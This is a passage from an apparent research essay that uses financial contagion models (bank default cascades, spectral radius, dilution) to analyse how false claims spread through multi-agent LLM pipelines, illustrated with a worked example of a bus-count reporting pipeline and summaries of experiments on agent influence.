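| Measured by Baumann and Starnini, depending on the post | 2% to 82% | At most 1% | 20% to 94% |

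Changing the simple rules' settings would not make them fit these results. A rule based only on the share of peers who support a post must give the same answer for 2 of 10 as for 20 of 100, but the model almost never shared the post in the first case and often did in the second. A rule based only on the number of supporters must make 2 at least as persuasive as 1. But the model shared the gun post 82% of the time when 1 of 3 peers supported it, and almost never when 2 of 10 did. The independent-chance rule fails for the same reason, since it ignores how many peers did not support the post.

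Dilution therefore occurs among agents, but it is weaker than among banks. The model shared the police post 69% of the time when one of its two peers had shared it, but only 23% when one of three had. As the number of peers grew, the effect of each peer that had shared kept falling, but less than proportionally. With 20 peers, the model became more likely than not to share once 28% to 34% of them had, or about 6 or 7 peers. With 152 peers, it took only 8% to 12%, or about 12 to 18 peers. With over seven times as many peers, the model needed only about two to three times as many of them to have shared, whereas Gai and Kapadia's banks would have needed over seven times as many defaults. If this model's behaviour is typical, an agent with many sources is easier to mislead than a bank model would predict.

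The content of the post mattered most when the model had few peers. When one of three peers supported a post, the model shared the four posts at rates of 2%, 20%, 23% and 82%, whereas with many peers it responded to the posts similarly. Many pipelines have agents with only a few sources, and a single value of β for all claims would be most misleading for those agents.

Sharing a post differs from accepting a false figure, because an agent told to maximise engagement may share a post that it would not rely on in its own work. The result also comes from one small model and one prompt, and nobody has tested whether the unusual response to the gun post would persist if the wording changed. The agents had no memory and saw only a count, with no arguments. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a rule based only on proportions or only on absolute numbers can fail, but it provides only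 weak evidence about which values to use in a research pipeline.

### One formula that contains the other rules

In Baumann and Starnini's simulated networks, an agent that declines to share gets another chance whenever one more of its peers shares. If f(m, k) is the chance of sharing in a single decision when m of k peers have shared, the chance that the agent has shared by that point is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

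If f always equals β, this becomes the independent-chance formula. If f jumps from 0 to 1 at a certain share or number, it becomes a threshold rule. Someone modelling a pipeline can therefore measure f and use whatever shape they find, without choosing between the rules in advance. The same research group used the measured response to forecast whole cascades, which is a harder test than matching single decisions.

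Whether to use f or F depends on how the agent reads. Suppose an editor accepts a false claim 10% of the time when one note makes it and 30% of the time when two do. If the editor reads both notes together and decides once, the chance that it accepts the claim is 30%. If it decides after the first note and again after the second, the chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%. Each time the agent rereads the claim, it has another chance to accept it, even if no new agent has adopted the error in the meantime. The formula assumes that the agent doesn't remember its earlier refusals. An editor with its previous reasoning in its context might be less likely to accept the claim on a later reading, or repetition might make it more likely to.

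Measuring f takes a manageable number of queries in a small pipeline. The editor in the one-way bus pipeline reads notes from four researchers, so there are only four values to measure, from one wrong note to four. At 200 queries each, that is 800 queries for one kind of claim. But the number of combinations grows with the square of the largest number of sources, so a team of 1,000 agents with a shared database would need some way to estimate the values it can't measure. Baumann and Starnini leave open whether models respond regularly enough for that.

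### Plausibility, source and persona move the threshold

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, asked models whether to accept a claim, rather than whether to share a post. A typical claim was that it would be 22°C in Boston the next day. They told each agent how many of its ten peers had accepted the claim and that the others "have not weighed in". The agent had to answer ADOPT or DECLINE, and they calculated the chance of adoption from the model's scores for the two answers. They mainly used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which is even smaller than mistral:7b, and repeated the experiments with a version of Mistral 7B.

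The chance of adoption followed an S-shaped curve, staying low with few supporters, then rising steeply and levelling off. This differs from the independent-chance rule, under which the first supporter adds the most and each later one adds less. Banerjee and Moghaddas define an agent's threshold as the number of supporting peers at which the chance of adoption reaches 50%, and they estimate values between whole numbers from the curve.

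That threshold varied a great deal. For the Mistral model, it was 2.1 peers for a forecast of 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C. The source mattered as much as the forecast itself. The Qwen model accepted a plausible forecast from 3 professional meteorologists, but needed 9.4 peers if they were "people known for spreading rumors". Agents that had read about a heat wave or a cold snap also needed considerably more support before they accepted 22°C. Agents with a credulous persona adopted both plausible and implausible claims after one peer had, while those with a sceptical persona never adopted them, even with all ten peers in favour.

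The assumption of a fixed threshold therefore fails for agents. Gai and Kapadia remark that banks have no choice over whether they default, so a bank's threshold follows from its accounts. An agent's threshold depends on the claim, who makes it, what else the agent has read and its instructions. Two false claims can therefore have quite different effects even when they travel along the same links. A misread number that looks reasonable is more dangerous than an absurd one, and a wrong note from an agent with "expert" in its name may spread further than the same note without that label.

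This variation is partly predictable. Banerjee and Moghaddas tested 27 combinations of claim, source and persona, and compared the thresholds with a model that adds one effect for each. The additive model accounted for 92% of the variation in Qwen's thresholds and 80% in Mistral's. If that held for working agents, one could measure the effects of plausibility, source and instructions separately and add them up, without testing every combination.

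But part of the S shape may come from the prompt. The standard persona tells the agent that if "enough trusted peers accept a claim", the agent tends to accept it too, unless the claim is clearly false. That is nearly a threshold rule in words, so it would be surprising if the model behaved very differently. Every agent also had exactly ten peers, so the experiment can't show whether the threshold is a share of peers or a fixed number. And the claims were forecasts, which no agent could check, whereas a reviewer with access to the city's table can look up the number of electric buses, whatever its peers say. The results are probably a better guide to claims that agents can't or don't verify than to those they do. Banerjee and Moghaddas also found that a belief was hard to remove once it had spread to a whole group, which none of the banking rules would help to predict.

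*The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (Feng, Hitz and colleagues, 2025) covers somewhat larger models. The researchers gave five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the same choices between energy policies and between messaging apps that human participants had faced. In both experiments, the models had lower average adoption thresholds than the humans, meaning they needed a smaller share of others to adopt an option before they did. The models differed widely in how much weight they gave to other people's choices. In the policy experiment, popularity accounted for 13% of the importance of all attributes for humans, 12% for GPT-5 mini, 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 51% for the older GPT-3.5. Replacing the model behind an agent could therefore change how errors spread, even if the network stays the same. However, the choices had no correct answer, and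 the method can't test whether only the share of adopters matters, because it assumes this.

### Which rule fits the bus pipeline

Applying any of these rules requires deciding what counts as a source. The editor reads four notes, but only one gives the number of buses, and that number is wrong. The wrong note is one of four sources if every link counts, but the only source if a note has to address the question. The other three don't offset the error, since a correct note about the price of chargers does not correct the number of buses. The difference hardly arises for banks, because every loan is part of the same total, and a borrower that repays reduces the lender's overall loss.

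The experiments don't show which way of counting is better. Banerjee and Moghaddas's prompt described the remaining peers as silent, and Baumann and Starnini's didn't say what the remaining peers thought. Neither team tested peers who contradicted the claim. For a factual claim in a report, it seems more sensible to count only the sources that say something about it and to treat silence as no evidence. Most claims in a one-way pipeline would then be rated as more dangerous than they appear from the layout, because each has a single source that nobody contradicts.

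In the one-way version of the bus pipeline, the editor, the reviewer and the writer each have only one source for the false figure. A share threshold is of little use here, because the share is always 100%. The independent-chance rule is a more reasonable starting point, provided that β, the chance that a link passes the error on, can differ between links and between kinds of claim. β probably depends mainly on whether the reader has other evidence and uses it. The agents in Gong and colleagues' tests had the evidence in front of them and usually kept their correct answers. The reviewer in the bus example never opens the table, so its β is likely to be much higher than theirs.

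The choice matters more in the shared-store version, where the editor may receive up to four notes with the same wrong number. With β = 0.3, the independent-chance rule gives a risk of 30% for one wrong note and 76% for four. A threshold of half the notes would give no risk for one and certainty for two or more, and an S-shaped response would lie between these rules. It would be better to measure how the editor responds to one, two, three and four wrong notes, with the other notes giving the correct number in some tests and no number in others. The notes should be about the pipeline's real tasks and carry the source labels the editor normally sees, since results from political posts and weather forecasts may not apply.

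## Calculating whether an error grows or dies out

A response curve gives the chance that one agent adopts an error from its sources. In a network with loops, that agent may pass the error back to those sources, so the error can keep spreading if it reaches new agents faster than other agents drop it. Xie and colleagues derive a condition for this from their model of agents, and economists have derived almost the same condition for banks. The condition works for networks with loops, but for a one-way pipeline the calculation always gives zero, however likely an error is to reach the final report.

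### Deriving the growth factor

Let s<sub>i</sub>(t) be the probability that agent i holds a particular false claim in round t. In Xie and colleagues' model, the probability in the next round is

s<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = (1 − δ) s<sub>i</sub>(t) + (1 − s<sub>i</sub>(t)) f<sub>i</sub>(t)

The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it, where δ is the correction rate, the chance per round that an agent drops an error it had adopted. The second term is the chance that the agent did not hold the claim but adopts it now. For f<sub>i</sub> the model uses the independent-chance rule, with one attempt per source per round:

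f<sub>i</sub>(t) = 1 − Π<sub>j</sub> [1 − β a<sub>ij</sub> s<sub>j</sub>(t)]

Here a<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 otherwise, β is the pass-on probability, and Π means the brackets for all the sources are multiplied together. The model also treats the agents' chances of holding the claim as independent. This is only an approximation, because two agents that read the same wrong note tend to be wrong together.

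Whether a small error grows depends on what happens at the start, when every s<sub>i</sub> is close to zero. The equation then becomes simpler in two ways. The factor 1 − s<sub>i</sub> is almost 1, so it can be left out. The chance of adopting the claim from at least one source is also almost the same as the sum of the chances for each source. For example, if an agent has two sources that each hold the claim with a probability of 1%, and β is 0.3, the exact chance is 0.5991% and the sum is 0.6%. What remains is

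s<sub>i</sub>(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ) s<sub>i</sub>(t) + β Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> s<sub>j</sub>(t)

Each agent keeps a share 1 − δ of its own probability and gains β times the total for its sources. How fast this grows depends on the links. Suppose that four agents all read each other and are equally likely to hold the claim. The total for each agent's sources is then three times its own probability. This multiplier of 3 is the spectral radius of the group's matrix of links, written ρ. In general, the spectral radius is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix, where an eigenvalue is a number by which the links can multiply a whole pattern of probabilities without changing its proportions. The fastest-growing pattern eventually dominates, and the error then multiplies in each round by about

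(1 − δ) + βρ

This is greater than 1 if βρ is greater than δ. Dividing one by the other gives the growth factor:

growth factor = βρ / δ

An agent holds an error for 1/δ rounds on average, so β/δ is roughly the number of times the agent passes the error along one link before dropping it. The spectral radius adjusts this number for how many links lead back into loops.

### The three versions of the bus pipeline

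Suppose that β is 0.3 and δ is 0.5 in the eight-agent pipeline. Both values are invented.

| | One-way | With return link | With shared store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Growth factor | 0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Multiplier per round in the long run | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

In the one-way version, no route along the links is longer than four steps, so errors can't keep multiplying and the spectral radius is 0. The return link creates one loop, between the editor and the reviewer. Each has one source in the loop, so the spectral radius is 1. In the shared-store version, the four researchers all read each other, as in the example above, so the spectral radius is 3.

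The model therefore predicts that a small error will die out in the first two versions and grow in the third. The third version has a growth factor of 1.8, but the error multiplies by 1.4 in each round because the change per round also depends on how many agents keep the error.

Even when the growth factor is above 1, the error may not reach every researcher. If R1 starts with the wrong number of buses, the simplified equation predicts that 1.4 researchers will hold it after one round and 1.96 after two. The full equation gives 1.4 and 1.45, and the number then settles at about 1.5 of the four. One researcher is already a quarter of the group, so the simplified equation's assumption that errors are rare fails almost at once. In a group this small, the error can also disappear by chance. There is a 17% chance that R1 drops it in the first round and none of the other three adopts it (0.5 ×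 0.7<sup>3</sup>). The growth factor is more informative for a team of hundreds, where an error can multiply before most agents hold it.

### The matching condition for banks

Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2016), in *Pathways towards instability in financial networks*, use DebtRank's matrix of loans relative to the lender's capital, Λ, to find out when a banking system amplifies shocks. In their model, lenders reduce the value of a loan as the borrower becomes more likely to default:

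h<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = h<sub>i</sub>(1) + Σ<sub>j</sub> Λ<sub>ij</sub> p(h<sub>j</sub>(t))

Here h<sub>i</sub> is again the fraction of its capital that bank i has lost. The function p gives the probability that a bank will default, given the fraction of its capital it has lost. The equation assumes that lenders recover nothing from a bank that defaults. If they recover something, one first reduces each entry of Λ by the share recovered.

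Bardoscia and colleagues prove that the system is stable if the largest eigenvalue of Λ is below 1. The exact form of p doesn't matter, as long as small losses raise the risk of default only a little and each further loss of the same size raises it by at least as much as the one before.

Suppose three banks form a circle, and each has lent 10 to the next and has capital of 20, so the largest eigenvalue is 0.5. A shock costs each bank 1% of its capital. Under DebtRank's proportional rule, each bank then loses another 0.5% because its loan is worth less, then another 0.25%, and so on, and the total approaches 2%. If each bank had capital of 8, the eigenvalue would be 1.25, and each loss would be larger than the last until the capital ran out.

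Xie and colleagues' condition has the same form. Their growth factor is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that contains β/δ for every link, so β/δ takes the place of a loan divided by the lender's capital. The denominator in both ratios measures the capacity to absorb damage, and doubling the capital or the correction rate halves the ratio. A bank's capital shrinks with each loss it absorbs, but agents in the model keep correcting errors at the same rate however many they have corrected.

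Loops that are stable on their own can be unstable together, so it isn't enough to check a banking network's links or loops one at a time. A single loop amplifies losses if the product of its entries is greater than 1, which can't happen if every loan is smaller than the lender's capital. But in one of Bardoscia and colleagues' examples, two loops of three banks share one bank. If every loan is 80% of the lender's capital, each loop returns only 51% of a loss to the shared bank (0.8<sup>3</sup>), but together they return 102%, so the system is unstable.

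The same thing happens in the shared store. There, β/δ is 0.6, and an error that goes from R1 to R2 and back has a weight of 0.36. R1 has a loop like this with each of the other three researchers, and the three loops together have a weight of 1.08. An engineer who tested the researchers in pairs would find that errors die out in every pair, even though errors can grow in the whole group.

The eigenvalue test for banks can fail when small losses barely affect the risk of default, because the system can then absorb small shocks even though the largest eigenvalue of Λ is above 1. The equivalent for agents is a threshold, such as adopting a claim only after two sources have made it. An error in one agent then doesn't spread, but the same error in several agents at once may. The growth factor can't represent this, because it assumes that an agent's response to several sources is the sum of its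 responses to each. For agents with the S-shaped response that Banerjee and Moghaddas measured, a growth factor below 1 would therefore suggest only that errors starting in one place die out.

### Why a growth factor of zero doesn't make a pipeline safe

Suppose β is 0.9 in the one-way bus pipeline. Its spectral radius is still 0, so its growth factor is too. But if R1 misreads the table, the editor, reviewer and writer each adopt the error in turn with a probability of 0.9, so the chance that it reaches the final report is 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 73%. With β at 0.3, it would be 2.7%. The growth factor is 0 for both pipelines because it describes what would happen over many rounds, and both finish their work after four steps.

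Xie and colleagues' experiments include two cases of this. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions, and counted how many agents adopted it. The one-way LangChain and MetaGPT pipelines both had a growth factor of 0, but an average of 89% of the agents in the LangChain pipeline and every agent in the MetaGPT pipeline adopted the notice.

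One-way pipelines need path probabilities instead. If only one route leads from the error to the report, the probability that the error reaches the report is the product of the pass-on probabilities along that route, which can differ from link to link. The calculation needs no separate correction rate because each agent writes only once and β already includes any correction it makes.

If an error can take several routes, it is safer to calculate its probability of reaching each agent in order. Suppose the planner mistakenly asks all four researchers about the whole fleet instead of the electric buses. With β at 0.9, the error has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of reaching the editor through each researcher, so the editor almost certainly adopts it. It then has an 81% chance of passing through the reviewer to the writer. Treating the four complete routes as independent would give 99%, which is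 too high because all four pass through the same reviewer, who can stop the error on every route by catching it once.

Many real systems have both loops and one-way parts. Bardoscia and colleagues point out that a banking system is unstable only if it contains an unstable group in which every bank can reach every other along the links. In the shared-store pipeline, the four researchers form such a group. The planner, editor, reviewer and writer are not part of any loop, so the growth factor of 1.8 applies only to the researchers. An analyst can find the risk to the report by working out how many researchers are likely to hold the error and then following the paths from them to the writer.

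With β at 0.3 and δ at 0.5, each researcher in the full model has a 38% chance of holding the error once the number of researchers holding it has settled. If the editor reads the notes at that point, the error has a 3.4% chance of reaching the writer. In the one-way version, which has a growth factor of 0, that chance is 2.7% if R1 starts with the error. The shared store spreads the error to other researchers, but it also gives R1 time to correct it. A pipeline with a much higher growth factor can therefore be only slightly riskier for the reader of the report. If β is high, a pipeline with a growth factor of 0 can be far riskier than both of these.

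### Fitting the pass-on probability to a codeword

These calculations are only as accurate as the values of β and δ. Xie and colleagues estimated both by putting a random codeword into groups of five agents. They ran each of four layouts 20 times, with five rounds per run, and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the exact codeword. Then they searched for the pair of values that best reproduced the average share of infected agents over time. The table's spectral radii and growth factors are calculated from the layouts and these fitted values.

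| Layout | Spectral radius | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Growth factor | Infected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some random return links | 0 to 1.7, depending on the links | 0.85 | 0.020 | Depends on the links | 82% |
| Star with links in both directions | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | Undefined | 100% |
| Every agent reads every other | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 59 | 98% |

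The chain's growth factor is 0, yet it ended with nearly as many infected agents as the layout with a growth factor of 59. Xie and colleagues fit the same equations to the chain as to the other layouts, but they don't calculate their criterion for it or warn that the criterion is always 0 for a chain. They do call the criterion a "theoretical heuristic" and say it isn't a calibrated predictor of risk.

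The fitted β falls as agents get more sources, so it can't be a fixed trait of an agent. Agents may rely less on each source when they have more of them, or β may fall because the model counts repeated copies as independent attempts. In the chain, an agent whose only source has the codeword adopts it with a probability of 0.92 per round. In the complete network, an agent whose four sources all have it adopts it with a similar probability, 0.84 (1 − 0.63<sup>4</sup>). If four copies are hardly more infectious than one, the model can match the data only by giving each copy a smaller β. Either way, using the chain's β for a complete network would greatly overestimate the spread.

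The fitting method may also contribute. Each fit used only four points on an average curve to set two values. It also gave every agent the same starting chance of infection, equal to the observed average after the first round. This ignores where the codeword began, which matters most in a chain, because an agent there can infect only the agents after it.

The values of δ are even harder to carry over to false claims. Agents have no reason to correct a meaningless codeword, so it is unsurprising that the fitted correction rates are close to zero. Dividing by such small numbers also makes the growth factor very sensitive to small changes in δ. For example, lowering δ from 0.025 to 0.005 in the complete network would raise the growth factor from 59 to 296, even though agents almost never drop the codeword at either value. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether βρ is greater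 than δ when δ is close to zero, instead of dividing βρ by δ.

### Influence between evaluators

Another approach is to measure each agent's influence on each other agent separately, which produces a matrix closer to the banks' Λ. Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, did this with three agents that ran on DeepSeek-chat and judged each other's answers. One was told to prefer structured answers, one was told to prefer evidence, and one had neutral instructions. Each agent could answer in five ways, such as step by step or by analogy. When another agent chose between two of its answers, an agent became more likely to reuse the method behind the chosen one. Liu measured how far an agent's mix of methods had moved after 20 rounds of judgements by one other agent.

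The six measured influences were between 0.14 and 0.30, and the spectral radius of the matrix was 1.39. Liu put a 1 in every diagonal cell, which assumes that agents fully keep their existing preferences. In Xie and colleagues' terms, δ is 0. With this diagonal, even tiny influences in both directions give a spectral radius above 1, the level at which preferences grow, as Liu acknowledges. Only the excess of 0.39 is informative, because it comes from the agents' influence on each other. If agents kept only half of a preference from one round to the next, the same influences would give a spectral radius of 0.89, and preferences would fade.

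Much of the excess may be random drift rather than influence. When Liu replaced the judges with coin flips, the spectral radius was still about 1.19. The measure records how far an agent's mix of methods moved but not in which direction, so drift counts as influence. Liu's statistical tests could not reliably separate the individual influences from this drift.

Liu also passed preferences from one agent to the next three times and multiplied the influences along the way, after which only about 1.3% remained. When every agent judged every other, preferences became more concentrated, but the diversity of methods fell by less than 2%. This fits the distinction between paths and loops, but the effect is small, and agents can't refute a preference by checking the city's table, as they could a false claim. Liu's matrix is therefore more useful as a design for an experiment than as a source of values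 for β. Someone could repeat the experiment with false notes, record how often each agent adopts each other agent's error, and include a control run for drift.

### How claims change from one agent to the next

*Hallucination Cascade* tracks factual claims through 500 runs on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Half the runs used two agents and half used three. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. This suggests that errors, unlike the codeword, tend to shrink along a chain.

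However, the fall is partly due to the order of the models. In the main runs, each model's average score exactly matches the average for its position, so GPT-5.3 must always have come first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. When the researchers changed the order, the last agent's score was about 0.27 if LLaMA-3-70B came last and about 0.33 if GPT-5.3 did. So later agents probably remove some errors, but the main figures overstate how many.

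The breakdown by claim is closer to what a pass-on probability requires. The table gives the share of claims that met each fate.

| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Still false, unchanged | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Made worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Correct claim wrongly changed or removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
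| Changed into a different claim | 2.1% | 1.3% |

If only unchanged and worsened claims count as passed on, about 34% of claims survived the first step and 24% the second. If weakened claims count too, the figures are 52% and 44%. Whether weakened claims should count depends on whether the next agent would rely on them. For example, a sentence that says the city "may have around 2,100 electric buses" is weaker than the original, but an editor could still multiply the number. These shares also include some claims that were originally correct, so they are only rough estimates of β.

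*Hallucination Cascade* also proposes an equation in which each agent's score in a chain is α times the previous agent's score plus a contribution from the original question. If α is between −1 and 1, the score settles, but not at zero, because every agent can add new errors. Xie and colleagues' model follows one false claim and ignores new ones, so a pipeline could have a growth factor well below 1 and still produce reports with many errors. The study design in *Hallucination Cascade* includes longer chains and planted errors, which would test the equation better, but the paper reports no results for them.

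### Agents also lose what is true

In the three-agent chains, factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. An agent can pass on fewer errors by passing on less information. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) measured how much information survives a single step, using records of 600 research tasks. After each web search, the study checked whether the agent's next message or tool call mentioned each result. In the 550 searches that returned only one result, the agent carried it forward 57% of the time.

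If the same rate applied between agents, only 19% of items would survive the three steps from a researcher to the writer. A false number that nobody checked would have the same path probability. But he measured the rate within one agent, from a search result to its next message, so the rate between agents may differ. He also didn't separate true results from false ones, and he counted a result as lost even if the agent had rightly ignored it as irrelevant. The finding therefore shows how much agents leave out, but not whether they leave out the right things.

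Interpreting a measured β requires knowing how many correct claims the agent keeps. Suppose an editor adopts 50% of false claims. If it also keeps only 50% of correct ones, it is summarising without checking, but if it keeps 95%, it is filtering out errors. The growth factor and the path probability are the same in both cases, but only the editor that keeps 95% makes the report more reliable. An experiment that plants false notes should therefore plant correct ones too and compare how many of each get through.

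Data from He also support the suspicion that β depends on how much else an agent reads. The share of results that the agent carried forward fell from 57% for single results to 50% for batches of two and 38% for batches of three, then stayed at roughly a third for batches of up to about 40. A crowded context may thus make an agent less likely to pass on a false note, but also less likely to pass on its correction.

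### What the measured values imply for the bus pipeline

With a correction rate of 0.5, errors grow in the shared store once β exceeds 0.17, and between the editor and the reviewer once it exceeds 0.5. Gong and colleagues measured 11% for agents with the evidence in front of them, which is below both limits. At that rate, the shared store has a growth factor of 0.67, and a researcher's error in the one-way pipeline has about a 0.1% chance of reaching the writer. At He's 57%, which is above both limits, the growth factor is 3.4 and the chance is 19%. Whether the agents see and use the city's table may therefore matter more than which of the three layouts the engineer chooses.

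The correction rate could affect the growth factor just as much. If researchers dropped an error only 5% of the time each round, because they rarely reopened finished notes, the shared store would have a growth factor of 6.7 even with a β of 0.11. The one-way result would stay the same because its agents never get a second chance to correct their work.

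## Deciding how many links each agent should have

The growth factor is lowest when agents have no links. Eight agents in a one-way ring, where each reads one other agent, have a spectral radius of 1. Eight agents that all read each other have a spectral radius of 7, so their growth factor is seven times as high if the other values stay the same. Economists who compared these two layouts for banks often concluded that the fully linked one was better, because links between banks also divide losses among them. How many links agents should have therefore depends on whether their links bring a similar benefit.

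### Sharing a loss around a ring or among everyone

*Financial Contagion* (Allen and Gale, 2000) models four regions whose banks keep deposits with each other. In normal times, many customers withdraw money early in two regions and few do in the other two, so banks that are short of cash can draw on their deposits elsewhere. This insurance works as long as the total demand for cash stays the same. If total withdrawals exceed the available cash, the deposits only move the shortage between regions, and banks have to liquidate long-term investments at a loss.

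When every region holds deposits in every other region, each takes a small part of the loss and the crisis doesn't spread. If the regions form a ring, with each holding deposits only in its neighbor, a shock of the same size falls mainly on one region, which may fail and pass the crisis on. Banks elsewhere in the ring could help, but they have no reason to liquidate anything until the crisis reaches them. If four regions instead form two separate pairs, a crisis in one pair can't reach the other, so having few links is dangerous only if those links connect the whole system.

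Allen and Gale's argument that a complete network is safer than a ring assumes that lenders divide a loss among themselves, but every agent that reads a false note gets the whole error. For agents that simply copy claims, the complete network is therefore worse than the ring.

### More links can make crises rarer but larger

Gai and Kapadia simulated networks of 1,000 banks with randomly placed loans, using the threshold rule that a bank fails once enough of its borrowers have failed. For each average number of links per bank, they generated 1,000 networks, made one bank fail in each, and counted a crisis if more than 5% of the banks failed.

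A failure can't travel far when banks average less than one link each because, as Caccioli explains, the network then consists of small separate pieces. The risk was highest with three to four links, when about 80% of the initial failures led to a crisis. With more than eight, a crisis occurred at most five times in 1,000 runs, but each time all the banks failed.

Dilution makes crises rare, but a random network still contains some banks with few borrowers, and the initial failure occasionally brings down a group of these. Banks with many borrowers then face several defaults at once, and their many links spread the failures to almost every bank. Gai and Kapadia conclude that a system's survival of past shocks is a poor guide to its future, because a shock of the same size can do far more damage if it hits a different bank.

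Smerlak, Stoll and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping systemic risk*, derived a formula for the number of links at which a single failure stops spreading. In one example, other banks owe each bank repayments worth 50.5% of its assets, and its buffer of capital and profit is worth 4.94%. If one borrower repays nothing, a bank with equal loans to k borrowers loses (50.5/k)% of its assets, so it survives if k is more than about 10.2. Agent designers could calculate a similar number only if they had both a fixed total to divide among the links and a known buffer.

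Baumann and Starnini found some dilution in the small model they tested, so agents may also be at risk when they have enough links to spread a shock but too few to dilute it. If working agents respond as that model did, adding sources could make cascades rarer but the remaining ones larger. A team of agents could then pass hundreds of tests and still fail completely on the next one.

### The safest network depends on the size of the loss

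Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, found that the best network for small losses can be among the worst for large ones. In their model, each bank earns a and owes v to outside creditors, such as depositors, who have first claim on its money. The difference, a − v, is what it has to spare. With n banks, the ranking of networks changes when one bank's loss exceeds

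n(a − v)

which is the amount that all the banks together have to spare.

Suppose eight banks have 1 to spare each, so the limit is 8. Each owes the same total to other banks, and this total is large enough to pass on the losses below. The table shows how many banks default, including the one that suffers the initial loss.

| Network | One bank loses 5.5 | One bank loses 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 5 | 8 |
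| Every bank owes every other | 1 | 8 |
| Two separate groups of four, complete within each group | 4 | 4 |

In the complete network, the bank that loses 5.5 absorbs 1 and passes on 4.5. Its seven creditors lose about 0.64 each, which they can afford. In the ring, the next bank bears the whole 4.5, so it fails too, and the loss shrinks by only 1 at each step. But a loss of 9 is more than all eight banks can absorb, and it spreads to every bank in either network. If the banks are split into two separate groups, the unaffected group's spare money can't help absorb the loss, so four banks fail even after the smaller loss. After the larger one, the same split protects four banks, and the failed banks' depositors bear what the group can't absorb.

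Several simultaneous losses have a similar effect to one large loss. If p banks each suffer the same loss, the limit for each loss is n(a − v)/p. In the example, the complete network would easily survive one loss of 5.5, but two would bring it down.

### Having more partners differs from depending on them more

An organisation can become more connected by having more partners, which *Financial Networks and Contagion* (Elliott, Golub and Jackson, 2012) calls diversification, or by depending more on its partners, which the paper calls integration. If 30% of a firm's value comes from shares in three other firms, spreading that 30% over ten firms increases its diversification, while raising the 30% to 60% increases its integration.

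In this model, a firm whose value falls below a critical level suffers a further sudden loss. For example, an airline that can't pay for fuel has to ground its planes and loses bookings as well. Increasing diversification at first connects the firms and lets failures spread, but later makes each firm less sensitive to any one partner. Increasing integration makes it easier for failures to spread but makes a first failure less likely, because each firm depends less on its own investments. Widespread cascades are therefore most likely when both are at intermediate levels.

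Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, proved that multiplying every debt between banks by the same factor makes the system more fragile, whatever its layout. The results differ because the firms in Elliott and colleagues' model share gains and losses on each other's investments, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues start with a bank that has already suffered a loss.

The distinction is useful for agents because a diagram of links shows only diversification. Integration corresponds to how much an agent relies on other agents instead of checking the evidence itself. The reviewer in the bus pipeline has one source and depends on it completely. If it opened the city's table, it would have the same number of links from other agents but depend on them much less. Gong and colleagues' finding that a message overturned 11% of agents' correct answers also measures integration, which an engineer can reduce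 without removing any links.

### Comparing answers can do the work of sharing losses

Agents can outvote an error, although they can't divide it among themselves. If several agents answer the same question independently and each is right more often than not, the majority is right more often than any one of them. Voting is the closest agents come to sharing risk, and it works better when each agent has more links.

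Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, weigh this benefit against the risk of contagion. In their model, an agent with d links compares d + 1 answers, its own and one from each neighbour. Each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others. The agent adopts the majority answer and breaks ties at random. To reach a target accuracy, it needs a minimum number of links.

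For the risk of contagion, they use a growth factor like the one in the previous section:

growth factor = q × τ × spectral radius

Here q is roughly the chance that an agent asserts a false claim after receiving it, and τ is the average number of times an agent exposes one neighbour to the claim before correcting itself. The product qτ replaces β/δ.

Their main example has 32 agents, with p = 0.65, τ = 0.12 and a target accuracy of 90%. All these values are illustrative. The table applies their formulas to networks in which every agent has the same number of links.

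| Links per agent | Chance that the majority is right | Growth factor if q = 1/3 | Growth factor if q = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 76% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 83% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 90% | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 24 | 94% | 0.96 | 1.92 |
| 30 | 96% | 1.20 | 2.40 |

The target requires at least 16 links per agent. With 15, an agent compares 16 answers and is right only 88.7% of the time, no more often than with 14, because the extra answer can create a tie. If q is 1/3, any number of links from 16 to 24 meets the target and keeps the growth factor below 1. If q is 2/3, errors can already grow at 16 links, so no network meets both requirements.

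Niu and colleagues prove that rearranging the links can't avoid this conflict. If every agent needs at least k links, the average number of links per agent is at least k. In a network where links work in both directions, the spectral radius is never below that average, so the growth factor is at least qτk. If qτk is 1 or more, no arrangement can bring the growth factor below 1. If qτk is less than 1, a connected network in which every agent has exactly k links, where one exists, has the lowest possible growth factor.

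In simulations with the same values, risk rose gradually instead of jumping. Niu and colleagues counted an outbreak when at least 7 of the 32 agents asserted the claim. With q at 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs at 16 links and 19.6% at 30. With q at 2/3, the figures were 26.6% and 58.4%.

### Where the conflict between accuracy and contagion disappears

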